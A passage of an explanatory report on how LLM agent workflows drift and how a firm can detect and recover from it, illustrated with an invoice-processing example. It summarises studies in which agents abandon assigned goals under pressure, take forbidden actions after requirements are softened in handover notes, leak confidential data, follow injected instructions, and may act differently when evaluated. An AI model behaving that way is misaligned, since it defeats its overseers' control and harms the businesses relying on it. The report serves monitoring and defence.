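| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 41 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 31 | 49.5 |

GPT-5.4 lost 5.7 points in its first round trip and only 0.6 in its tenth. Differences between documents probably explain part of this. If half the documents never lost anything and the other half lost 11.4 per cent of their remaining content every time, the average after one round trip would be 94.3 per cent, the same as GPT-5.4's. After ten, it would be (1 + 0.886¹⁰) / 2, or about 65 per cent, because half the documents would still be perfect. Repetition may also matter, since each test has only 5 to 10 pairs of edits and some are used twice. Laban and colleagues found that repeating a single edit did less damage than rotating through several.

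The loss slows but doesn't stop. In runs extended to 100 interactions, GPT-5.4 fell to 58.7 per cent. The table also shows that a short test can't rank models for a long job. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two interactions and nearly 16 points apart after 20.

### How far the benchmark applies

When Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools to read and write files and run code, the models' final scores fell by about 6 points on average. GPT-5.4 dropped from 71.5 to 68.3. With tools, the models processed two to five times as much text, and they still rewrote many files directly when they could have changed them with code. But the researchers describe their harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, as basic.

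All three work at Microsoft, which later published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes the benchmark as a stress test and argues that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools. That is plausible, because even a simple program can detect that a ledger has lost ten rows, but the post gives no figures for how much such measures help.

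The round trips are also artificial. Few people split a ledger and merge it again ten times without checking it, and anyone who checked would catch some of the worst failures. But the score may be too generous in another respect, because half-finished edits are easier to reverse, and the models carried out only part of the instruction in 16.7 per cent of a sample of 12,409 steps.

Newer models have since replaced the three leaders, so the percentages are probably out of date. GPT-4o scored 14.7 per cent, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, scored 71.5. But the underlying difficulty remains. *DocOps* (2026), a later benchmark of 210 document-editing tasks, tested models inside agent harnesses and found that performance still fell substantially when a task required the agent to keep track of more steps or preserve a file's structure. Its tasks differ too much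 from the earlier benchmark's to compare the scores directly.

For the invoice firm, the text at risk is the supplier notes, which a model rewrites about 20 times a month. Updating a note is easier than reorganising a ledger, so the firm will probably lose less than 28 per cent of its notes each month. It can still avoid most of the risk by having the model write only a new dated entry, which ordinary code adds below the old ones without changing them. The notes will get longer, so the matching agent will have more to read.

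### Aims that shift under pressure

Goal drift can occur even when a workflow's records are fine. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one version, the model had to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Emails from unhappy investors and news about more profitable competitors pushed it towards making money, although none of these messages contained a direct instruction to change its goal.

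All four models drifted to some degree, though stating the goal more firmly in the prompt reduced the drift considerably. In the harder test, the agents had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still kept almost entirely to its goal after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. The agents were more likely to keep polluting stocks they already held than to buy more, so a monitor that checked only purchases would have missed much of the drift.

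Arike and colleagues then tested whether drift occurred because the original instruction had become too distant. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, drift was much lower in nearly every case. Next they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with nonsense, and drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of the earlier replies in their context. Most of the correlations weren't statistically significant, so the researchers treat the evidence as only suggestive.

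Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models and a different score for each step t:

GDₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 × (Sₜ − Mₜ) / Tₜ

S is the money in stocks that fit the assigned goal, M is the money in stocks that conflict with it, and T is the total budget. The score is 0 if all the money fits the goal and 1 if all of it conflicts. With 80 million dollars in the right stocks and 20 million in the wrong ones, the score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.2. Putting 60 million in the right stocks and leaving 40 million uninvested also gives 0.2, so idle money counts half as much as misplaced money. Because the score describes the current portfolio, an agent's score returns to 0 if it corrects its mistakes.

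Only GPT-4o mini drifted. The newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, stayed at or close to 0 for 30 steps under pressure.

### Taking over from a weaker model

Menon and colleagues then gave each newer model the full transcript of a 30-step run in which the weaker GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had it continue for ten steps. The instructions were the same as before. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further from the goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, but only GPT-5.1 did so in a longer test with a change of goal.

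The effect depends on the task. In a second simulation, the agent ranked emergency room patients. It was instructed to put insured patients first but pressured to put the sickest first. After the same kind of takeover, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues think the simpler task may explain the difference, though a model's own preferences about patients could also affect the result. Both simulations offer a choice between two goals, and the stock-trading takeover used a single GPT-4o mini run, so the experiments can't show how often working pipelines inherit drift.

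They do show a risk in the common arrangement where a cheap model handles routine work and passes difficult cases to a stronger one. The stronger model may treat the transcript as an example of how to do the job. Testing the stronger model on fresh cases wouldn't reveal this, because the newer models were nearly perfect when they started fresh. A safer handover would give the stronger model the original instructions and the current state of the work from the firm's own records, and leave out the cheap model's replies.

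The instructions should also cover work the old model has already done. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the goal applied to existing holdings as well as new money. For the matching agent, that would mean rechecking the day's earlier matches. The invoice firm can largely avoid the problem by starting a new session for each invoice. If the agent handled the day's 500 invoices in one session, every questionable approval would become an example for the next invoice.

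### Notes written from notes

An agent that hands over work without the transcript usually has to summarise it, and summaries lose information. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) studied this with 56 small text games whose rules the player has to discover. It compared a single agent that played eight rounds and kept its whole history with eight agents that played one round each and left the next a note of at most 300 characters. The rules of every game fit into 300 characters, so the limit alone can't explain a failure.

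All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight rounds, the chain had reached the level the single agent reached after about four. Between 19 and 48 per cent of what a model gained from its history was not passed on in the notes.

A chain of agents that passed on the complete record did as well as a single agent, so changing agents did not itself hurt performance. When each note stayed at 300 characters but its writer could read the full record, the chain recovered 70 to 82 per cent of the loss in the games where the loss was largest. Most of the loss therefore came from summarising earlier summaries. Telling the writers to record their evidence or keep a structured list made little difference.

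The full record helped in these games, while GPT-4o mini's transcript did harm in the stock-trading simulation. Liu's record contained only the screen contents and the agent's actions, without its reasoning. The agents also had no assigned goal to drift from. A firm should probably pass on a record of what happened without the previous agent's commentary.

The invoice firm's notes job builds on the previous night's notes, so it summarises summaries. The firm could rebuild each supplier's notes once a month from the original emails and the match results, though this would take more model calls. Rebuilding wouldn't remove false information in the emails themselves. If a clerk deletes the invented fuel surcharge from the notes, the next rebuild will put it back unless it also uses the clerk's correction.

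Errors in an agent's notes can also be self-reinforcing. Liu cites research in which agents copied a wrong record into later tasks, and other work in which a stored conclusion influenced the observations that later seemed to support it. Suppose the supplier notes include the last price the firm paid, and the matching agent accepts anything up to 2 per cent above it. A supplier who raises the price by 2 per cent every month will charge about 27 per cent more after a year (1.02¹² is about 1.27), and no single invoice will look unusual. The agent should compare each price with the purchase order, which doesn't change when the firm overpays.

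### Requirements that turn into remarks

A handover note can record a requirement but make it seem optional. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewing agent finds that a document needs security approval before anyone sends it outside the company. The handover note mentions the approval but describes it as a formality. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and sends the document anyway.

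Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 trials in which the reviewer had correctly identified such a requirement. When the note carried the requirement over directly, it always remained binding, and the next agent never took the forbidden action. After several stages of compression, the requirement was no longer binding in 97.2 per cent of the notes, and the agent took the forbidden action in 31.9 per cent of trials. When the notes deferred responsibility for the approval, the requirement was lost less often (76.7 per cent), but the agent took the forbidden action nearly twice as often (60.8 per cent).

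These percentages don't estimate how often the problem occurs in practice, because the tasks were invented, a model simulated all the stages of compression in one response, and the default rules let the final agent ignore anything phrased as a caveat. The repairs are more informative: in one set of damaged notes, restoring the full requirement reduced forbidden actions from 85.2 per cent to none. In another set, an explicit stop label was enough on its own, while a description of the missing approval left the rate at 73.4 per cent.

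An instruction to check for authorisation also reduced forbidden actions to 1.6 per cent, but it left the notes unchanged. A team that looked only at the final action would think the problem was solved, even though the next step to read those notes could still go wrong.

If the invoice firm puts a supplier's payments on hold, it should store the hold as a field in the supplier record, and the payment code should check that field. The nightly job can then reword the account of the dispute repeatedly without releasing the money.

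### Changes around the pipeline

A workflow can also start behaving differently even when its notes and records are sound. For example, if the firm calls a model by a general name, the provider may switch that name to a new version without anyone at the firm changing anything.

New versions are often better. In DELEGATE-52, GPT-5.1 scored 60.5 per cent after 20 interactions, GPT-5.2 scored 66.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 71.5. But GPT-5 led GPT-4.1 by 2.6 points after two interactions and trailed it by 1.2 points after 20. The 1.2-point gap may be due to chance, but a team that had run only the short test would have wrongly expected the upgrade to improve results in longer runs.

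An update can also affect an ability that the usual tests don't measure. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from* (2026) examines knowledge edits, which alter a model's parameters to change individual facts. After 1,000 edits, one model answered multiple-choice questions exactly as well as before but was substantially worse at judging which retrieved document to believe. Providers produce new versions by other methods, so this is only indirect evidence about their updates. But the matching agent has to weigh an invoice against the supplier notes, and a test of general knowledge wouldn't show whether an update had changed how it does that.

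Small changes to a prompt can have large effects. *Insights Generator* (2026) describes an automated tool that revised an agent's prompt between rounds of testing. In the second round, it added an instruction to write a best estimate when unsure, since "an approximate value is better than a missing one". The agent's score fell from 0.80 to 0.58. In 12 of the 13 tasks that newly failed, the agent had filled a cell that should have stayed empty. An accounts clerk tired of blank order numbers could easily add the same instruction to the extraction prompt.

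A new prompt may also fail to take effect in a session that is already running. Menon and colleagues replaced the goal in the system prompt with its opposite after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept following the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. So when the invoice firm changes an instruction, it should end any open sessions and start new ones.

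Input changes are the easiest to overlook because nobody at the firm makes them. GPT-5.4's final score in DELEGATE-52 was 91.4 per cent for documents of about 1,000 tokens but 59.9 per cent for documents of about 10,000. A supplier that replaces one-page invoices with long monthly statements might cause a similar decline.

Irrelevant material does more harm after many interactions than after a few. Removing the unneeded files raised GPT-5.4's score by only 0.4 points after two interactions, but by 6.3 after 20. If the firm changed its search tool so that the matching agent received more documents, a brief trial might show no harm. The firm should record the versions of the model, prompt and tools with every output, so that someone who notices a problem three months later can check what changed and when.

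## Detecting drift and recovering from it

Drift is hard to see in a running workflow because each day looks much like the day before. The firm needs something fixed to compare the workflow with, and it has to start setting that up before launch.

### Before launch

A baseline is a measurement of how the workflow performs when it works as intended. The invoice firm could run 1,000 past invoices with known answers through the whole workflow and record the error rate. It should also record figures that don't require known answers, such as the share of invoices with blank order numbers and the share that the matching agent accepts. Code can count these on every invoice, so a sudden change may show up within a day. If the blanks disappear overnight, the model may have improved or it may have started guessing order numbers.

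The firm then pins its versions by calling the model by a dated version name, storing every prompt and tool description under a version number, and switching off automatic updates. Providers eventually retire old models, so pinning only postpones a change, but it lets the firm choose when to switch and test the replacement first. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend being able to roll a system back to known-good behaviour, which requires the firm to keep its old prompts and tools.

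Finally, the firm keeps an untouched original of every document. The workflow can read the stored emails and attachments but has no permission to change them. The agencies advise the same for logs.

### While the workflow runs

Checks should compare each document with the original, because comparing it with the previous day's version can miss slow damage. Suppose each nightly rewrite corrupts 0.5 per cent of a supplier's notes, and a check raises an alarm when more than 1 per cent changes overnight. The alarm never goes off, but after 20 nights about 9.5 per cent of the notes are wrong (1 − 0.995²⁰). Notes also change for good reasons, so the firm has to check them against the original emails and any corrections by staff.

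A seeded case is an invoice with a known answer that the firm mixes in with the real ones. If a change causes errors on 5 per cent of invoices like the seeded ones, 20 seeds a week have a 64 per cent chance of revealing it within the week. The payment code has to recognise the seeds so that it never pays them, but the models shouldn't be able to tell them from real invoices, because the agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation.

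Cases with known answers also help check a model judge, which can drift too. *Who Drifted* (2026) has the judge score a fixed set of these cases, called anchors, alongside the live outputs. If the anchor scores change, the judge has changed. If only the live scores fall, the workflow or its inputs are the more likely cause.

To stop an agent's aim from shifting, the software should restate the goal and start from a clean context at set points. For the matching agent, this means starting a new session for each invoice. A longer job could restart after every 20 actions, carrying over only the current state of the work.

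Every stored note needs a source and an expiry date. The note about the invented fuel surcharge would then read "15 per cent surcharge, from the supplier's email of 4 March, expires 2 June unless purchasing confirms it". Expiry also removes true notes, so somebody has to renew the ones worth keeping.

After any change to the model, prompt or tools, the firm reruns its test set before the new version handles real invoices. The set should include a long test, such as 20 rewrites of the same notes, because short tests in DELEGATE-52 did not reliably predict performance on long runs.

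| Control | Drift it catches or prevents | Drift it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the original | Errors that build up in documents and notes | False statements that were already in the original |
| Seeded cases | Changes in the model, prompt, tools or judge | New supplier layouts, because the seeds stay the same |
| Clean restarts | An agent copying its own earlier behaviour | Bad notes, which the agent reads again after restarting |
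| Sources and expiry dates | Outdated notes and claims with no source | A false claim that staff confirm |
| Rerunning the test set | Harm from a change the firm knows about | Changes in the inputs, and changes nobody announced |
| Random samples of real invoices | A higher error rate, whatever the cause | Rare errors and small increases |

### How many invoices to check

Someone checks the random sample by hand, so its size matters. If 1 per cent of invoices contain an error, the chance that a random sample of n invoices includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This chance reaches 95 per cent at 299 invoices. If the error rate were 0.1 per cent, the firm would need to sample 2,995 invoices for the same chance.

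A sample of 299 is enough to find out that errors exist, but the firm already knows they do and wants to know whether they have become more common. Suppose it checks 300 invoices a week and the baseline error rate is 2 per cent, so an average week has 6 errors. If it raises an alarm at 14 or more, a false alarm occurs about once in 305 weeks, or six years. If the error rate doubles to 4 per cent, the average rises to 12 and each week has a 32 per cent chance of reaching 14, so the firm would wait just over three weeks on average for the alarm.

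Most of those weeks would still look suspicious. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, uses this evidence by adding up the excess from week to week. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) gives the usual formula:

Uₜ = max(0, Uₜ₋₁ + Xₜ − μ₀ − K)

X is the number of errors this week, μ₀ is the normal weekly average, and K is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart raises an alarm when the running total, U, reaches a limit, H. With μ₀ = 6, K = 2 and H = 8, the firm subtracts 8 (μ₀ + K) from each week's errors and adds the result to U, which never goes below zero. Three weeks with 11, 10 and 12 errors bring U to 3, then 5, then 9. The chart raises an alarm in the third week, although no single week reached 14 errors.

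| True error rate | Average wait with an alarm at 14 errors | Average wait with the CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (no drift, so a false alarm) | 305 weeks | About 370 weeks |
| 3% | 14 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 4% | 3.2 weeks | 2.6 weeks |

The CUSUM helps most with small increases. It halves the wait for an alarm when the rate rises to 3 per cent, but saves only a few days when the rate doubles. The usual approach, described by the software company SAS, is to choose limits that make the average wait long when nothing has changed and short after a shift.

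Both methods depend on an accurate baseline. A test on 1,000 invoices that finds 20 errors is consistent with a true rate from about 1.2 to 3.1 per cent. If the true rate was 2.5 per cent all along, the alarm at 14 errors would go off about once a year without any drift.

The calculations also assume that errors are independent, but a supplier's new layout can cause many errors at once. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that monitors may need to look for changes in how each result depends on earlier ones. A simpler precaution is to sample large suppliers separately. A supplier that sends 1 per cent of the invoices appears only about three times in a weekly sample of 300. If the model started misreading all of that supplier's invoices, the overall error rate would rise only from 2 to about 3 per cent.

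### What false alarms cost

If the firm sounded the alarm at 10 errors, it would detect a doubled error rate in an average of 1.3 weeks instead of 3.2, but false alarms would rise to about four a year.

Suppose investigating each false alarm takes two days and costs 600 euros. The firm handles 2,500 invoices a week, so a doubled error rate means 50 more wrong ones. If one error in ten costs 150 euros, as in the earlier example, each week of delay costs 750 euros. The lower limit would save about 1,400 euros each time the rate doubled but cost about 2,450 euros a year in extra false alarms, so it would save money overall only if the rate doubled at least about twice a year. Frequent false alarms also lead staff to ignore real ones.

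Testing too often can easily cause false alarms, because each test adds another small chance of one. *Who Drifted* examined a common method that compares recent results with the baseline after every new observation, using a 5 per cent significance test each time. On two datasets without drift, this method raised an alarm in 75 and 67 per cent of runs. A method designed for continuous testing did so in about 3 per cent.

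The firm should set its alarm limits using periods when nothing has changed. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) picks the most sensitive limit that keeps false alarms on drift-free conversations below a chosen rate. It also counts a signal as an early warning only if the signal raises an alarm before measured accuracy does. The firm could apply that test to its count of blank order numbers.

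No single CUSUM limit will suit every workflow. *KAISEN* (2026) tried three limits on 48 runs of clinical risk models, and none detected the drift in every run. With the middle limit, all 27 false alarms came from five runs. *KAISEN* therefore recommends no default and advises choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate first, then calibrating the limit on local data.

Checking a weekly sample of 300 invoices takes ten hours at two minutes each. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) supplements a limited number of human labels with a model's predictions. In a question-answering test, this shortened the average time to an alarm and kept false alarms below the target. The firm would still need some human labels because the predicting model can also be wrong.

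### SafetyDrift: predicting trouble within a run

A weekly sample is too slow when an agent can read confidential files and email them out within a few minutes. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, try to predict such a violation while the run is still going. They record three things after every step:

- the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, on a five-point scale from none to credentials
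- the most powerful kind of tool it has used, from read-only access to the network
- whether its actions are fully, partly or not reversible

Twelve rules sort the resulting 60 combinations into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. An agent that has read sensitive data, used the network and done something irreversible is at the "violated" level and can't leave it, because nobody can take back the data once it has been sent.

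Dhodapkar and Pishori treat the levels as a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. They estimated the chances from 285 runs by Claude Sonnet. An agent at "mild" has a 74 per cent chance of staying there at the next step, a 13 per cent chance of moving to "elevated" and a 13 per cent chance of going straight to "violated". An agent at "elevated" has a 7 per cent chance of moving to "violated" at the next step. The chance of a violation within two steps of "mild" is therefore 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07, or about 24 per cent. Within five steps it is 46 per cent.

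The chance of a violation depends heavily on the type of task. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the "mild" level had an 85 per cent chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance stayed below 5 per cent from every level. The monitor therefore uses separate estimates for each type of task and raises an alarm when the predicted chance is too high. In 72 test runs, it caught 36 of 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 safe runs. A model judge that assessed one step at a time caught 53 per cent of the violations and flagged 38 per cent of the safe runs.

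Most of that success may come from knowing the type of task. All 100 communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the other 157 runs did. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run before it started would have nearly matched the monitor, catching 97 per cent of the violations and flagging 12 per cent of the safe runs.

The definition of a violation is also crude. The classifier's input includes which tool the agent used but not the contents of an email, so a summary with all the personal details removed may still count as a leak. The invoice firm's email step reads confidential prices and writes to suppliers, so its ordinary work would probably count as a violation too. The firm would have to redefine a violation as a breach of its mandate and collect its own runs. In the experiments, accuracy improved little after about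 200 runs.

Dhodapkar and Pishori also calculate that every agent eventually commits a violation if it runs unsupervised for ever. That result is of little use to the firm, since real runs end, and the runs in their paper averaged 8.3 steps. The method also monitors only one run at a time, so it can't detect notes that get slightly worse every night.

### Finding the last good state

When an alarm turns out to be real, the firm should first stop payments and save a copy of the current records as evidence. It then has to find out when the trouble began.

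If the firm has kept 30 nightly versions of a supplier's notes, it can check the middle one against the original emails. If that version is sound, the damage came later; otherwise, it came in that version or an earlier one. Repeating this on the remaining half each time finds the first bad version in about five checks. This works only if an error stays in the notes once it appears.

Within a single run, the fault often starts well before anyone notices it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the larger of its two collections of runs, the first fault typically appeared 18 per cent of the way through. In 72 per cent of all the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. A problem was flagged in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the faulty information. The agents often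 changed their next action without correcting the false information behind it.

Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. A language model made these judgements and nobody has checked them against human annotation, but they suggest that the firm should repair the cause before restarting anything.

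*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this search. An outside detector supplies a suspected starting point. A small language model then checks the steps backwards from there until it finds several in a row that fit the task. It looks for several because an agent can briefly return to its task and then drift again. For each bad step, the model lists what the agent changed and uses the tools' documentation to judge whether each change is reversible.

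What happens next depends on the type of drift:

- If the agent only read things and the cause was a passing error, the software returns it to a point before the drift.
- If the agent only read things but the cause is still there, such as a hostile email in the mailbox, the software also adds a warning about it.
- If the agent changed anything outside its own context, the system hands the case to a person.

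El Hamraoui and colleagues tested the first two types on 40 tasks with simulated apps, using injected instructions to cause the drift. When the cause was temporary, a GPT-4o agent completed 35.3 per cent of the task goals without drift, none when it drifted without recovery, and 27.5 per cent with recovery by the small model. Before its special training, the small model recovered nothing. When the cause persisted, the agent completed 42.5 per cent without drift and 35.0 per cent with recovery. The weaker GPT-4o mini completed 20.0 per cent without drift but only 7.5 per cent after recovery, because it often failed to use the warning.

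With only 40 tasks, a difference of a few points means little. The drift also began suddenly with a planted instruction, so the results are weak evidence about slow changes. The invoice firm would most need the system to reverse changes itself, which it doesn't yet do.

### Why clearing the context isn't enough

Clearing a model's context changes what the model reads next, but it doesn't undo changes the agent has already made in the database, in files or at the bank. If the matching agent wrongly approves 40 invoices and the firm then starts a new session, the payment code will still pay all 40.

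In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when software restores only one part of an agent's state, its context or its working files. Their system saves both together in a checkpoint. When the agent gets stuck, it can return to an earlier checkpoint with a short note on what went wrong. They tested the system on 82 engineering tasks in which a program checked the work and reported the first unmet requirement.

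| What the software restores | Tasks completed by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Nothing, the agent just carries on | 62.2% |
| Context and files, with a note on the failed attempt | 87.8% |
| Context and note, but not files | 43.9% |
| Files and note, but not context | 65.9% |
| Context and files, without a note | 51.2% |

Restoring the context without the files was worse than restoring nothing. The agent's context returned to an earlier point, but the files still contained changes from the abandoned attempt. Restoring both without a note was also worse than restoring nothing, probably because the agent repeated its mistakes.

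In one task, an agent had to catalogue deliberately damaged test files without altering them, but it used the wrong setting and the program overwrote the files. When the agent carried on without rewinding, it made new damaged files that didn't match the originals. With AgentRewind, it went back to just before the mistake, kept its earlier repairs and finished the task. AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's workspace, so it can't reverse a network request or a change in another company's system.

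### Undoing what the workflow has written

The invoice firm has to deal with each kind of change separately:

| What the workflow changed | How the firm can correct it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice records and match results | Extract and match again from the stored emails | Payments based on the old results |
| Supplier notes | Restore the last good version and add later facts from their sources | Decisions based on the bad notes |
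| Scheduled payments | Cancel them before the bank processes them the next morning | Late payments to honest suppliers |
| Completed payments | Ask for the money back or deduct it from the next invoice | A loss if the supplier refuses or has disappeared |
| Emails | Send a correction | Confidential information that the recipient has already read |

Corrections for the last two rows are compensating actions, which offset an effect that the firm can't erase. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that automate this. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step when it builds the workflow, then runs these actions in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS records completed actions so that a separate agent can undo them. POLAR itself works out the recovery sequence before the action happens, so that a person can inspect it before approving the action. This would show the invoice firm that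 a payment had no reliable recovery sequence while the firm could still stop it.

The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that SagaLLM assumes a compensating action exists and that the system can reconstruct the earlier state, assumptions that fail for irreversible effects. The survey recommends two measures from database engineering: how much recent work a recovery may lose and how long it may take. The invoice firm might accept losing one day's match results and being offline for two days, as long as it never pays an invoice twice.

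An agent restored after a crash can make the same payment twice. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that transfers money just before a malicious payee makes it crash. The software restores the agent to a point before the transfer, and the agent tries again. The model generates a new reference number, so the bank treats the second transfer as a separate payment. None of the 12 agent frameworks in the paper's survey guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. ACRFence records irreversible effects so that a restored agent can't unknowingly repeat them.

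Duplicates can also occur without an attacker, when a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost. Wang and colleagues' study of failed runs cites *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark that causes one such fault per run, in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53 per cent of trials. An idempotency key, which is an identifier that stays the same when software repeats a request, lets the receiving system recognise the repeat. In the LIMBO benchmark, also cited by Wang and colleagues, adding such a key to every write cut duplicates from 28 to 4 per cent.

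The key has to come from something the model can't alter, so ordinary code should derive it from the stored email and attachment. If the invoice firm built the key from the extracted invoice number, a corrected reading after recovery would produce a new key, and the firm could pay the same invoice again. The code should also close each purchase order once the firm has paid it in full, which blocks a second payment if the supplier sends the invoice again in a new email. If a confirmation is missing, the code should check with the bank whether the payment went through before retrying.

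## Placing human review and approval

The firm can't recover every loss, so it may want a person to approve payments before it sends them. Like the other controls, human review has a catch rate, a false alarm rate and a cost. Its catch rate varies more than that of ordinary code because it depends on how often errors turn up, how long the reviewer has been working and what the screen shows.

### Where a reviewer can sit

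Suppose a full review of one invoice takes three minutes, with the original email and the purchase order open. Reviewing all 10,000 invoices would take 500 hours a month, the work of about three full-time employees. If the automated checks flag 5 per cent of invoices, reviewing only those takes 25 hours.

| Where the review sits | Invoices a month | Hours a month | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
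| Before every payment | 10,000 | 500 | Nearly every invoice is correct, so attention lapses |
| On exceptions only | 500 | 25 | Misses errors that no check flagged |
| On a random sample | 1,200 | 40 | Measures the error rate but stops few errors |
| After scheduling, with the power to cancel | 400 | 20 | Too late once the bank has processed the payment |

The random sample is the 300 invoices the firm already checks for drift each week. These checks are quicker, at two minutes each. In the last row, someone looks at the 20 largest scheduled payments every afternoon, while the firm can still cancel them.

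In the earlier example where the checks were independent, reconciliation and a second model caught 176 of the 200 errors. If the 500 flagged invoices include those 176, the reviewer finds an error in about one invoice in three. The 24 remaining errors are spread over roughly 10,000 invoices, so someone reviewing everything would find one in about every 417 invoices. At three minutes per invoice, that is almost 21 hours of work between errors.

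Reviewing the 9,500 unflagged invoices is also poor value. It would take 475 hours, which costs about 17,800 euros at the rate used earlier for investigating alarms. Even a perfect reviewer would find only 24 errors. If one in ten of those errors costs the firm 150 euros, the review would save 360 euros a month.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws in code, distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it.

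*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that closely resembles invoice checking, in which 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Each person checked ten tables. The researchers scored the last seven, four of which contained planted errors. People caught 82 per cent of errors such as a confused digit and about 77 per cent of values from the wrong cell, but only 31 per cent of errors they couldn't recognise without applying the rules in their instructions. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference.

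Those catch rates matter even for the exception queue. If the invoice firm's reviewer recognises 80 per cent of the 176 flagged errors, the other 35 go back into the payment run with a person's approval. The checks missed only 24 errors, so the firm would gain more from improving the review of exceptions than from extending review to everything else.

Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced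 ones.

Training in AI use doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician, those who received suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free suggestions.

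The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. The invoice firm therefore can't use an error-detection rate measured in radiology. It has to measure what share of errors its own reviewers catch, for instance by planting known errors in the queue.

### When errors are rare

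In visual search experiments, people miss more targets when targets are rare. Most of the evidence above comes from tasks with many errors, as does one of the better results for human review. *For the record*, a review of voice software in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. The same reviewers might have done much worse if only one note in 400 had needed correcting.

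Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on a much rarer problem. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software, and in manual mode it asks the user for permission before many actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

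Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts. These figures don't show how much of the drop came from rarity and how much from tiredness, since both increased with session length. The testers also had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic published the results to support an automatic check that it sells as part of its product.

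At the testers' overall rate, someone reviewing all the firm's invoices would catch about three of the 24 remaining errors, and at the late-session rate about one. An accounts clerk handling real money would probably catch more.

Adding those testers to the automatic check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of the 116 it allowed. At their overall rate, they would have refused about 16. A person who reviews what an automatic check has already passed has fewer cases to catch, and those cases are harder to spot.

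Planting errors can help measure how many errors reviewers catch. It can also help when real errors are rare, because it gives reviewers something to find. Measuring a catch rate takes a fair number of planted errors, though. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent.

### Approval fatigue

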